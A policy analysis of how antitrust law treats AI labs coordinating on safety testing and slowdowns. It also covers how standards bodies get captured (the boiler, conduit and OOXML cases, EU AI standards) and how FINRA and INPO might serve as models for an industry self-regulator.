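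However, the definition excludes agreements that restrict what the participants produce or sell outside the venture, and most agreements that restrict their other research and development. It therefore excludes a promise not to release a failing model and, even more clearly, a general slowdown.

Tim Schnabel and co-author Crane, who want new legislation, argue in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that the joint-venture route will generally be unavailable because fast-moving researchers can't stop to draft formal contracts. That seems right for an engineer who wants to phone a competitor about a new jailbreak, but it is less convincing for a permanent testing body, which would need a written contract anyway to protect the test questions.

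### Would a closed body of labs qualify?

A body consisting only of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly fail the 2004 Act's tests of openness and balance. It is less clear how much more the body would need to pass, because the courts have hardly interpreted the Act.

The AMTSO case came close to settling the matter. AMTSO conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members but maintained that it qualified. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) argued that AMTSO should have to prove that it met the requirements. It also argued that balance mattered most because a dominant group can get around all the other requirements. For instance, a rule that requires 70% of the votes is little evidence of consensus if one group holds more than 70%.

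In the earlier example of a body with 26 members, the six frontier labs had 23% of the votes under equal voting and 74% under ETSI's weights. By the Justice Department's reasoning, using ETSI's weights would put the body's protection in doubt, even though 20 of its members weren't frontier labs.

The judge dismissed the case on other grounds and left the question open. Schwabe, a firm with a client to defend, warned that if the department's view prevailed, standards bodies would have to prove at trial that they qualified, and the Act would be of little use to them. The concern is reasonable because a small non-profit wants to avoid the trial as much as the damages.

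A standards body can show balance by using a quota. ASTM International, a large American standards body, doesn't let a committee vote on a standard unless users, consumers and general-interest members together have at least as many votes as producers. Contreras (2019), in *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, doubts that quotas achieve much, because small expert groups drawn largely from industry do most of the drafting. He notes that the original 1980 version of the federal circular emphasised inviting a broad range of interested groups and didn't require a particular mix. On that view, a body with more vendors than testers might still qualify if anyone affected could join, but a closed body would fail under either approach.

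Failing to qualify doesn't make a body illegal. The body loses only the cap on damages and the guarantee that a court will apply the rule of reason, and AMTSO won its case without either protection.

The labs could also divide the work to suit the law. An open consortium could write the test method and claim the protection for standards bodies. The labs, the custodian and the tester could sign a separate contract for the secret work and file it as a joint venture. Security requires the same division, and it would give the labs some protection of their own. They would still have no protection for a promise to withhold a model.

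### Asking the agencies first

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. The department answers in a business review letter, and the FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Replies often take months, according to Schnabel and Crane. That is too slow for an urgent warning but might be acceptable for the founding rules of a testing body.

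A favourable letter from the Justice Department offers limited assurance. The IEEE got one in February 2015 for changes to its patent policy, but according to Contreras, opponents kept attacking the policy as unbalanced. In 2020, under different leadership, the department issued a supplement that backed away from parts of the letter. Such letters also don't bind customers, competitors or state attorneys general, all of whom can sue.

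General guidelines would cover more companies. In 2000 the two agencies issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew as outdated in December 2024. The guidelines normally treated a collaboration as safe from challenge if the participants together had no more than 20% of each affected market, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology think tank. In 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. ITIF wants the 20% rule back, but the leading labs would almost certainly exceed that share. The Mercatus Center suggested something more useful to them, that the agencies normally apply the rule of reason to coordination on standards and safety testing.

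### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The same argument arose over cybersecurity a decade earlier. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that lawyers were advising companies not to share information about cyberattacks with competitors. The agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing. Companies still worried about private lawsuits, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act.

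Under that law, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for a cybersecurity purpose. Schnabel and Crane concede that the law may not have changed much about what was legal. Its advantage is that a lawyer advising an engineer can approve an exchange after reading one clause.

A lab that warned others about an attempt to steal a model's weights would have a good claim to this protection. A warning about a jailbreak is less clearly covered, and a score on a biological-weapons test isn't information about a cyber threat. The law's future is also in doubt, because Congress has renewed it only temporarily. In June 2026 Roll Call reported that political objections were holding up a long-term renewal, while a draft AI bill would extend the law through fiscal year 2035.

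### Europe

US permission wouldn't protect the labs in Europe, where they also sell their models. EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including agreements to limit production or technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat an agreement on a standard as normally harmless if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can get the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. A body that misses a condition has to assess the effects of its agreement, but it isn't automatically breaking the law. A published test method could easily meet all four conditions, while a closed, compulsory test with secret questions would miss at least three.

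The guidelines' main concern about information exchange is that it can reveal what a competitor plans to do next. They favour older and combined data, and describe pools in which each company sees its own data and only combined figures for the others. US airlines use a similar arrangement for flight data, so a custodian that reported averages to the labs should be acceptable under both legal systems.

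A European case about diesel cars should concern anyone planning a slowdown in AI development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. The agreement broke antitrust law even though it didn't fix prices. Labs that slowed development to protect the public would have a far better motive than the carmakers, and EU law allows restrictive agreements whose benefits to consumers are large enough. But the labs would have to prove those benefits and show that the restriction was indispensable.

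### The Banks and Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would give AI companies a narrow exemption from US antitrust law. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in the House. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents the bill, which is considerably broader in scope, mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, including distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model.

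The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks: theft or weaponisation of AI by hostile countries; help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious disruption of infrastructure; loss of human control over an AI system; AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers; and unauthorised access to a model. Under the Act, companies could share information and help each other with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, but only after sending the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the proposed restriction.

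| Agreement | 1984 research law, as amended | 2015 cybersecurity law | Banks and Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test method | Protects a qualifying standards body, or labs with a joint-venture contract | Only for tests of cyber threats | Protects work on the six risks |
| Test results | Protects exchanges that a joint venture needs | Only information about cyber threats | Protects exchanges about the six risks |
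| No release after a fail | Excluded | No protection | Protects it after notice |
| General slowdown | Excluded | No protection | Protects it after notice, if the sole aim is to reduce a listed risk |

The safeguards are fairly strong. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action had another purpose. Companies receiving information would need internal controls to keep it from sales teams and others who might misuse it. The attorney general could ask a court to stop even a well-meant delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

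The bill has some gaps. It sets no waiting period after the notice and no maximum length for a delay. Its ban on using the exemption for price-fixing and boycotts refers only to the information-sharing clause, although the requirement of a sole safety purpose should stop most abuses of the delay clause. Because the notices would be secret, customers might not learn why a product was late.

The exemption might offer labs less protection than it appears to, because a company that leads the field or is short of computing power gains commercially when everybody slows down. Opposing lawyers would argue that this gain was a substantial purpose of the agreement, and the company would have to persuade a court otherwise, perhaps years later. The clause on sharing information carries the same burden of proof, but a lab that had warned a competitor about a stolen model could meet it much more easily.

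Supporters also tried to put an exemption into the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Latta's June proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate delays. The July bill expressly protects the agreement to delay as well. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier that year. That exemption had not become law by October, when AI companies were still asking Congress and federal regulators for one.

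### The argument over an exemption

The dispute became much more public in September, when Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. A few days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He worries that large companies could use regulation to burden smaller rivals and use an exemption to stop competing with each other. The administration took a similar line in October, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

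Ferguson isn't against all cooperation between competitors. Felstead notes that he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024. The request he criticised was broader than the July bill, so his objection is weaker against sharing information about stolen models than against a coordinated slowdown.

OpenAI said that it didn't need a waiver. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves AI labs in general more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. He is probably right about test methods and carefully limited exchanges of results.

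Schnabel and Crane make the best case for legislation, though they aren't neutral, because their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, advised the bill's sponsors. They argue that legal uncertainty does harm even if most cooperation is legal, because cautious company lawyers won't let researchers call their counterparts at other labs. Their main example is distillation by Chinese companies. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust worries had made its members cautious even about discussing ways to detect distillation, and that they hadn't discussed fighting it at all. He also testified that the US lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation.

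This is better evidence than a general complaint about lawyers, because it identifies a conversation that didn't happen. But it comes from the head of a group whose members would benefit from the exemption, and antitrust is a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to share anyway. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also hold the labs back.

Schnabel and Crane defend the clause on delays with a subtler example. A 2026 executive order asked labs to give the government 30 days to review a new model before release. Several labs might be willing to allow more time, but any lab that did so alone would fall behind its rivals. The labs could solve this problem by agreeing on a longer period, but that would look like an agreement to limit output.

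The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether firms that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of AI for safety reasons need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt review letters from the competition agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, and thought guidance would be easier to change. The same expert objected to asking the agencies to balance safety against competition, saying they lack both the authority and the knowledge to do so.

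These are good reasons to be wary of protecting slowdowns, but weaker reasons to reject an exemption for sharing security information, which the Chamber's question didn't really cover. Guidance can't stop private lawsuits, as companies discovered after 2014, and Congress has already written a workable clause for cyber threats. The sponsors might do better to separate the two halves of their bill, since the half on delays attracts most of the suspicion and is less likely to reassure a company's lawyers.

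Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that state governments can authorise labs to coordinate on safety without breaching federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long allowed states to replace competition with regulation in this way, but it protects private companies only if the state clearly adopts the policy and actively supervises what they do. State officials would have to review the labs' decisions, because the state's approval alone would not protect the companies.

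A government could also impose the pause itself. Felstead points out that if a law required every developer to stop when a model crossed a set threshold, the labs would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. They would need no exemption, but someone other than the labs would have to choose the threshold.

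## How a standards body comes to serve some of its members

Someone who sets a danger threshold could choose one that their employer's models pass. That would be capture, because the standards body would be serving a member instead of its purpose. Influence alone isn't capture, because a company may win an argument by being right. Despite China's rise at ISO and IEC, for example, Barrett concluded in 2024 that any capture of the two bodies was "yet to become apparent". He found that European countries, not China, had more influence than their record of innovation would predict.

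A company can try to capture a standards body by controlling the chair or the drafting, packing a vote with supporters, paying for other people's seats, prolonging the process until poorer participants give up, or defining a standard's scope so that its rivals bear the cost. The best evidence comes from two US court cases about boilers and electrical wiring.

### A competitor writes the official answer

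The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 US states had adopted by the early 1980s. The code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, since a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer with a device that included a time delay.

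The US Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes what happened next. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as chairman, and he answered the question he had helped write.

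Hardin called his answer "unofficial", which meant he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. It went out on ASME letterhead with a staff member's signature and implied that time delays were unsafe. This didn't follow from the code, because a manufacturer could place the device high enough to allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then told customers that Hydrolevel's product didn't meet the code.

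By the time Hydrolevel complained, James chaired the subcommittee. ASME conceded in June 1972 that the code didn't ban time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. A later internal investigation cleared everyone without discovering James's part in the original letter. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets except the lawsuit, and had received only salvage value for them.

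The letter was part of a longer effort. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James because of his skill at getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products. The executive called this a "planned strategy" and credited it with helping the company win more than 70% of the market.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though ASME had gained nothing from the scheme. The majority reasoned that if a standards body were liable only for misconduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to look for any. The dissenters worried that such damages could destroy a non-profit. They had a point about fairness, since the two companies behind the letter had settled for a total of $800,000, while ASME eventually paid $4.75 million. But the threat of damages seems to have worked. ASME began publishing its interpretations of the code,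 and the extra scrutiny revealed a few that needed correcting.

A body that tested AI models would have to answer similar questions all the time. A lab might ask whether it could use its own software tools to draw out a model's abilities. If a rival's employee wrote the reply, a strict answer could delay the lab's launch by weeks while looking like a technical detail.

### A meeting full of new members

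In 1980 a manufacturer of plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls, asked the National Fire Protection Association to allow plastic conduit in its electrical code. The code, which many state and local governments adopt as law, then allowed steel conduit but not plastic. An expert panel supported the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

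Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest US maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people, according to the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in the case. Allied alone brought 155, including the wife of a sales director. The steel companies paid over $100,000 for memberships and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. None of the recruits spoke about the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390 and would have passed without their votes.

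The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had got around the rules without breaking them. The plastic manufacturer sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. The Supreme Court rejected Allied's argument that it had only been lobbying for a law. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that a company may present evidence to a standards body and argue hard for its position, but risks liability if it stacks the vote.

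The jury also found that Allied had acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was dangerous. The concern had some scientific basis, because burning plastic might release toxic fumes in a high-rise building. The association nevertheless approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. A lab that packed a vote on a danger threshold might be just as sincere, but that would be a poor defence.

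### Microsoft's document format

Packing a vote is harder at ISO and IEC, where countries vote, but a company can try to win over one national committee at a time. In 2007 Microsoft wanted ISO and IEC to adopt Office Open XML (OOXML), the format behind its Word and Excel files. Both bodies had already adopted a rival format that IBM supported, and governments were beginning to demand open standards when they bought software.

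In Sweden, more than 20 companies joined the national committee at the last minute. Most were Microsoft partners, and the committee voted yes. A Microsoft employee had emailed partners, encouraging them to join and offering marketing support in return. Microsoft said the offer broke its own policy and had been withdrawn. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote, but only because one participant had voted more than once. Sweden then abstained.

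Several countries had also upgraded their membership shortly before the international ballot, which gave their votes more weight, and most of them supported OOXML. The proposal still failed in September 2007. 53% of participating members voted yes, short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were against, just over the 25% limit. After a week-long meeting in Geneva to revise the text, enough countries changed their votes for it to pass in March 2008, with 75% in favour and 14% against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, and ISO and IEC rejected the appeals that August.

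This is weaker evidence of capture than the two court cases. IBM lobbied hard on the other side, and some countries may have switched because the revised text was better. But the affair also disrupted unrelated work, because some of the countries that had upgraded stopped voting afterwards and the committee on document formats struggled to get enough votes.

### Routes that leave less evidence

A member that outlasts poorer participants breaks no rule, which may be why no court has decided a comparable case. One expert told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Other interviewees said that poorer countries send smaller delegations and often abstain. A committee's membership list can therefore make participation look more balanced than it is.

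Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a campaign group's investigation of Europe's AI standards, reported similar problems. An expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. An official on one national AI committee said that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards, although such committees can list over 100 members.

Control over a standard's scope is the hardest route to prove. The best example concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. According to an expert who spoke anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory, large US technology companies pushed for Europe to use it as the quality-management standard under the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also editing the European one. If Europe had adopted the international standard, companies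 that already followed it would have had little to change.

ISO/IEC 42001, though, is mainly about risks to the organisation, while the EU AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the argument delayed work on the European standard by more than a year, and that the committee eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line. The claims about the companies' motives are allegations, but the European Commission did rule that ISO/IEC 42001 didn't meet the Act's requirements.

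AI labs could also use a standard's scope against each other. Suppose a standard required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within an hour. A lab that runs its model on its own computers could comply easily, but a developer that publishes its model's weights could not. The rule might still be justified, so it would be hard to tell whether the labs had written it for safety or to get rid of a competitor.

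### Who writes Europe's AI standards

CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing standards for the AI Act, don't publish the membership of their joint AI committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to reconstruct the list, mostly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and found 143 people.

| Type of organisation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
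| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the committee members Corporate Europe Observatory identified. The method has limits, because some members don't mention the committee online and the group couldn't confirm everyone who did. The Commission put the total number of experts at over 200, though several insiders thought the list looked accurate.

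The count is better evidence that industry is the largest group than that a few technology giants dominate. More than half of the company representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for US companies, including four from Microsoft, four from IBM, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Another four worked for Huawei. Together, US companies and Huawei supplied about 12% of all the people found.

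Headcounts probably understate these companies' influence, however. National delegations vote on strategic decisions and drafts, and a multinational can join the committees of several countries. One expert described people from seven countries voicing similar opinions: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position its national committee agreed. In France, industry made up more than half of the national AI committee and civil society 4%. In Britain, two of the committee's 89 members came from civil society.

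The committee's chairman, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies usually have more resources than non-profits, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can". The Commission acknowledged in January 2025 that industry had a majority, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

A year later, the European Commission gave a different picture of the committee's membership. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The Commission has no official figures of its own, and the questionnaire results are on an internal platform that outsiders can't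 read.

Both counts could be roughly right, because much depends on how one classifies consultants. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independent, the corporate share would have fallen from 55% to 38%. Some may well be independent, but consultants on the committee don't have to say publicly which clients they represent. So the makeup of one of Europe's most important AI committees is still uncertain, even though it has met since 2021.

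The frontier labs have mostly ignored the European committee rather than captured it. Few of the large companies on the list are frontier labs. Google took part, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent.

### The case for letting companies in

OpenAI's absence illustrates one problem with limiting companies' involvement. If the leading developers take no part, they have less reason to follow the result, and outsiders may not know enough to write a useful test. The Commission made a similar argument against applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to standards committees. Those rules would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider, and with them much of the technical knowledge the work needs.

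The history of the internet partly supports the argument. Roberts and Ziosi recall that ISO had little success writing internet standards because companies and engineers supported newer organisations such as the IETF. But internet protocols are network standards, which companies want anyway. A demanding safety standard also needs companies to participate, but their participation doesn't guarantee a good result.

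Economists have found both benefits and bias in industry-led standards work. Justus Baron, Yann Ménière and Tim Pohlmann reported in 2014 that consortia seemed to encourage research on a standard when companies were investing too little in it, and to reduce duplicated research when companies were racing for patents. But Timothy Simcoe linked a slowdown at the IETF between 1993 and 2003 to the commercial conflicts that came with the internet's growth. Aija Leiponen found in 2008 that companies gained influence over the formal mobile-phone standard by joining outside consortia, where they could align their positions beforehand.

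Leiponen's finding matters most here because the frontier labs already meet privately in the Frontier Model Forum. If they joined an open committee on dangerous-capability tests, they could arrive with an agreed position that nobody else had seen, and the committee might mistake their agreement for a consensus of independent experts.

### What the remedies have achieved

The usual remedy is to balance interest groups, for example with a quota like ASTM's. Such a rule would have made the steel companies' plan harder to carry out, but it depends on putting people in the right group, and consultants are hard to classify. A waiting period is simpler. The National Fire Protection Association now lets people vote at its technical meeting only if they have been members for at least 180 days, so a company can no longer sign up new voters the week before.

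Limits on votes per company group, such as 3GPP's, wouldn't have stopped Allied or Microsoft's partners in Sweden. Allied also recruited sales agents and their employees, who worked for separate businesses, as did the people from Microsoft's partners. To catch this, a body would have to ask who paid for each member's seat. The European committee couldn't currently enforce any cap because, according to the Commission, its platform records only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

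Europe has gone further than most in paying for civil-society seats. The EU gives a combined total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in standards work of all kinds. They have no vote, but they have some influence over AI standards. The small-business organisation runs the working group on risk management and quality management, the trade unions lead a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation mostly observes.

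This shows that funding can help people take part in standards work, but not yet that it changes the standards. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said the effect would become clear only after the votes. Funding can also end. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that most concerns about a new AI protocol came from people inside the industry, and suggests that budget cuts and unfilled seats may have "hollowed out" civil society.

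There seems to be little evidence about independent directors, but the court cases suggest that a board needs a broad mandate as well as independence. ASME's investigators never learned who had drafted the letter, and the fire association's board checked only whether the steel companies had obeyed the rules. Directors who could examine drafts, question staff and overturn an unfair result might have caught both schemes years before the courts did.

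Publishing decisions has worked better. ASME found and corrected errors once it began printing its interpretations. Barrett recommends that standards bodies also publish votes, proposals and how much each participant contributes. By contrast, the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else took part or whom they work for, unless those people agree or the information is in the official minutes. The rule can make discussions franker and protects individuals from pressure, but it also hides the fact that one company is speaking through seven delegations.

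Government oversight stopped a questionable standard in at least one case, when the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. Seven Commission officials follow the European committee as observers, and in February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the draft standards. If the final versions are inadequate, it can refuse to recognise them and write its own. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes another check earlier in the process, in which the Commission's internal scrutiny board would examine certain bills on product rules to make sure they don't hand lawmaking to standards bodies. A frontier AI body could follow the same principle by letting a committee design a danger test while a government decides how much danger is acceptable.

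The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in the European Commission's supervision in her decision of 25 November 2026 (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

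Courts are a slow last resort. The Supreme Court ruled in the Hydrolevel case 11 years after the letter about the company's device, and in the steel case eight years after the steel companies packed their meeting. A frontier model would be out of use long before such a ruling.

### When outsiders can't check

Anyone could read the boiler code and see that Hardin's answer didn't follow from it, but outsiders couldn't check a body's grading this way if it kept its biological-weapons questions secret. If an adviser from one lab persuaded the graders to treat a rival's borderline answers as dangerous, the rival would learn only that its model had failed.

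| Remedy | What remains of it when the work is secret |
|---|---|
| Balance between interest groups | The body can publish how many seats each group has, but every extra seat is another possible leak |
| Vote limits per company group | Almost everything, if members must tell the body who owns and pays them |
| Funded civil-society seats | A voice in the meeting, but little ability to consult colleagues or alert the public |
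| Independent directors | Most of it, if they can read everything and hire their own experts |
| Published votes | Totals and the names of people who stood aside, with reasons published later if they are safe |
| Government oversight | Most of it, if officials can inspect the material |

A confidentiality agreement would hurt civil-society members the most. They rarely have enough votes to win, so much of their power comes from telling the public about bad decisions, which the agreement would prevent. A lab could also cite their presence as evidence that the process was fair. They would need the right to publish a dissent after an independent reviewer had removed the hazardous details.

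Inspection works much better. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, shows that the Commission let her examine documents it had obtained from the standards bodies, although the public still couldn't see the committee's minutes or membership. An AI body could give an inspector the same access to test questions, grading decisions and correspondence with labs. Everyone else would have to trust the inspector, so neither the labs nor the body's managers should be able to choose or dismiss them.

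Some safeguards work without showing outsiders anything hazardous. The body could ban lab employees from ruling on a competitor's model and require two people to approve every interpretation of the rules, which would have made Hardin's letter harder to send. A lab that failed a test could ask an outside expert with access to the questions to review the grading on its behalf.

The inspector could also compare how often close decisions favoured the founding labs with how often they favoured other companies. But with perhaps 20 models a year, the inspector would detect only blatant favouritism this way. Someone who knows enough biology to recognise an unreasonable decision would still have to read the decisions individually.

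## Self-regulators with enforcement powers and the labs' planned authority

A lab could help write a danger test, take it honestly, fail it and release the model anyway. Standards bodies mostly publish a document and leave enforcement to others. W3C, for example, can't fine a company whose browser ignores a web standard. No US law makes a frontier lab pass a shared danger test before it releases a model.

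A self-regulatory organisation goes further, because it makes rules for its members and can discipline them. For decades, two American bodies have made companies accept regular inspections. One oversees stockbrokers and is the reported model for SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The other oversees nuclear power plants, where an accident at one company can harm all the others.

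### How FINRA makes brokers comply

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees about 3,200 US brokerage firms and more than 600,000 of the people who work for them. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of brokers. It spends over $1 billion a year, mostly from fees on the industry.

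FINRA's power starts with membership. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and for ordinary brokers FINRA is the only one. A broker that leaves FINRA therefore has to leave the business, whereas a company that leaves W3C can still make browsers.

FINRA drafts its own rules but needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, to adopt most of them. The SEC publishes each proposal for comment and normally has 45 days to approve or reject it, although extensions can lengthen this to 240 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself.

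FINRA's examiners then check whether firms follow the rules. They visit the riskiest firms about once a year and the others at least once every four years, and they can demand documents and testimony. If a firm refuses to hand over its emails, for example, FINRA can send it a notice and suspend it 21 days later. If the firm still hasn't responded three months after the notice, FINRA's rules call for its expulsion.

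Other cases go to a hearing before a FINRA officer and, usually, two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. FINRA imposed its largest penalty in June 2021, fining the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordering it to pay customers about $12.6 million plus interest. FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions, and anyone can look up a broker's record online for free.

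FINRA's bylaws require more public governors than industry governors on its board. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones. Unlike ETSI, FINRA therefore doesn't allocate votes simply by members' size.

### What FINRA missed

The public seats are partly the result of a scandal. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, a stock market that NASD then owned, hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The SEC made NASD spend an extra $100 million over five years on enforcement and give at least half of its board seats to people from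 outside the industry. The dealers paid about $1 billion to settle lawsuits.

This was capture, and a government agency with power over NASD ended it. NASD had shown little sign of doing so by itself.

FINRA also missed two of the largest frauds in American history. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had given it credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, who was running a $7 billion fraud. Staff didn't pursue the warnings properly, partly because they thought FINRA had no authority over the certificates of deposit he was selling. Examiners had also repeatedly inspected the brokerage of Bernard Madoff, a former member of NASD's board, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business that FINRA had no power to examine. The SEC had that power and also missed the fraud.

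A body for AI labs could easily make the same mistake about scope. If it examined only models about to go on sale, it would have no reason to look at models labs used internally, or at the badly isolated test environments behind the 2026 break-ins.

In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges were concerned that a private body was using power that belongs to the government. A purely private club wouldn't raise that concern, but it also wouldn't have the legal power to put anyone out of business.

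### INPO and the accident at Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Its operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so they had time to notice the problem. Engineers warned that the same thing could happen elsewhere, but the warning never reached the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve stuck open there, the operators made much the same mistake at nearly full power, and part of the core melted.

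After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. Around 2010, it had roughly 400 staff and a budget of about $100 million a year.

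About every two years, INPO sends a team of perhaps 20 people to each plant, including engineers and operators from other companies. They spend about two weeks watching control-room shifts, maintenance work and emergency drills, and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which are stricter than the legal minimum. INPO then presents the findings to the company's chief executive and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

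INPO doesn't publish its ratings, but it has shown them to the assembled chief executives at its annual conference. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees found that embarrassing executives in front of their peers was one of INPO's most effective tools.

INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and human errors from every plant. Its analysts pick out the important ones and send recommendations to the whole industry. The next team to evaluate each plant checks whether it has acted on them. The Frontier Model Forum has not described any comparable follow-up on the warnings its members exchange.

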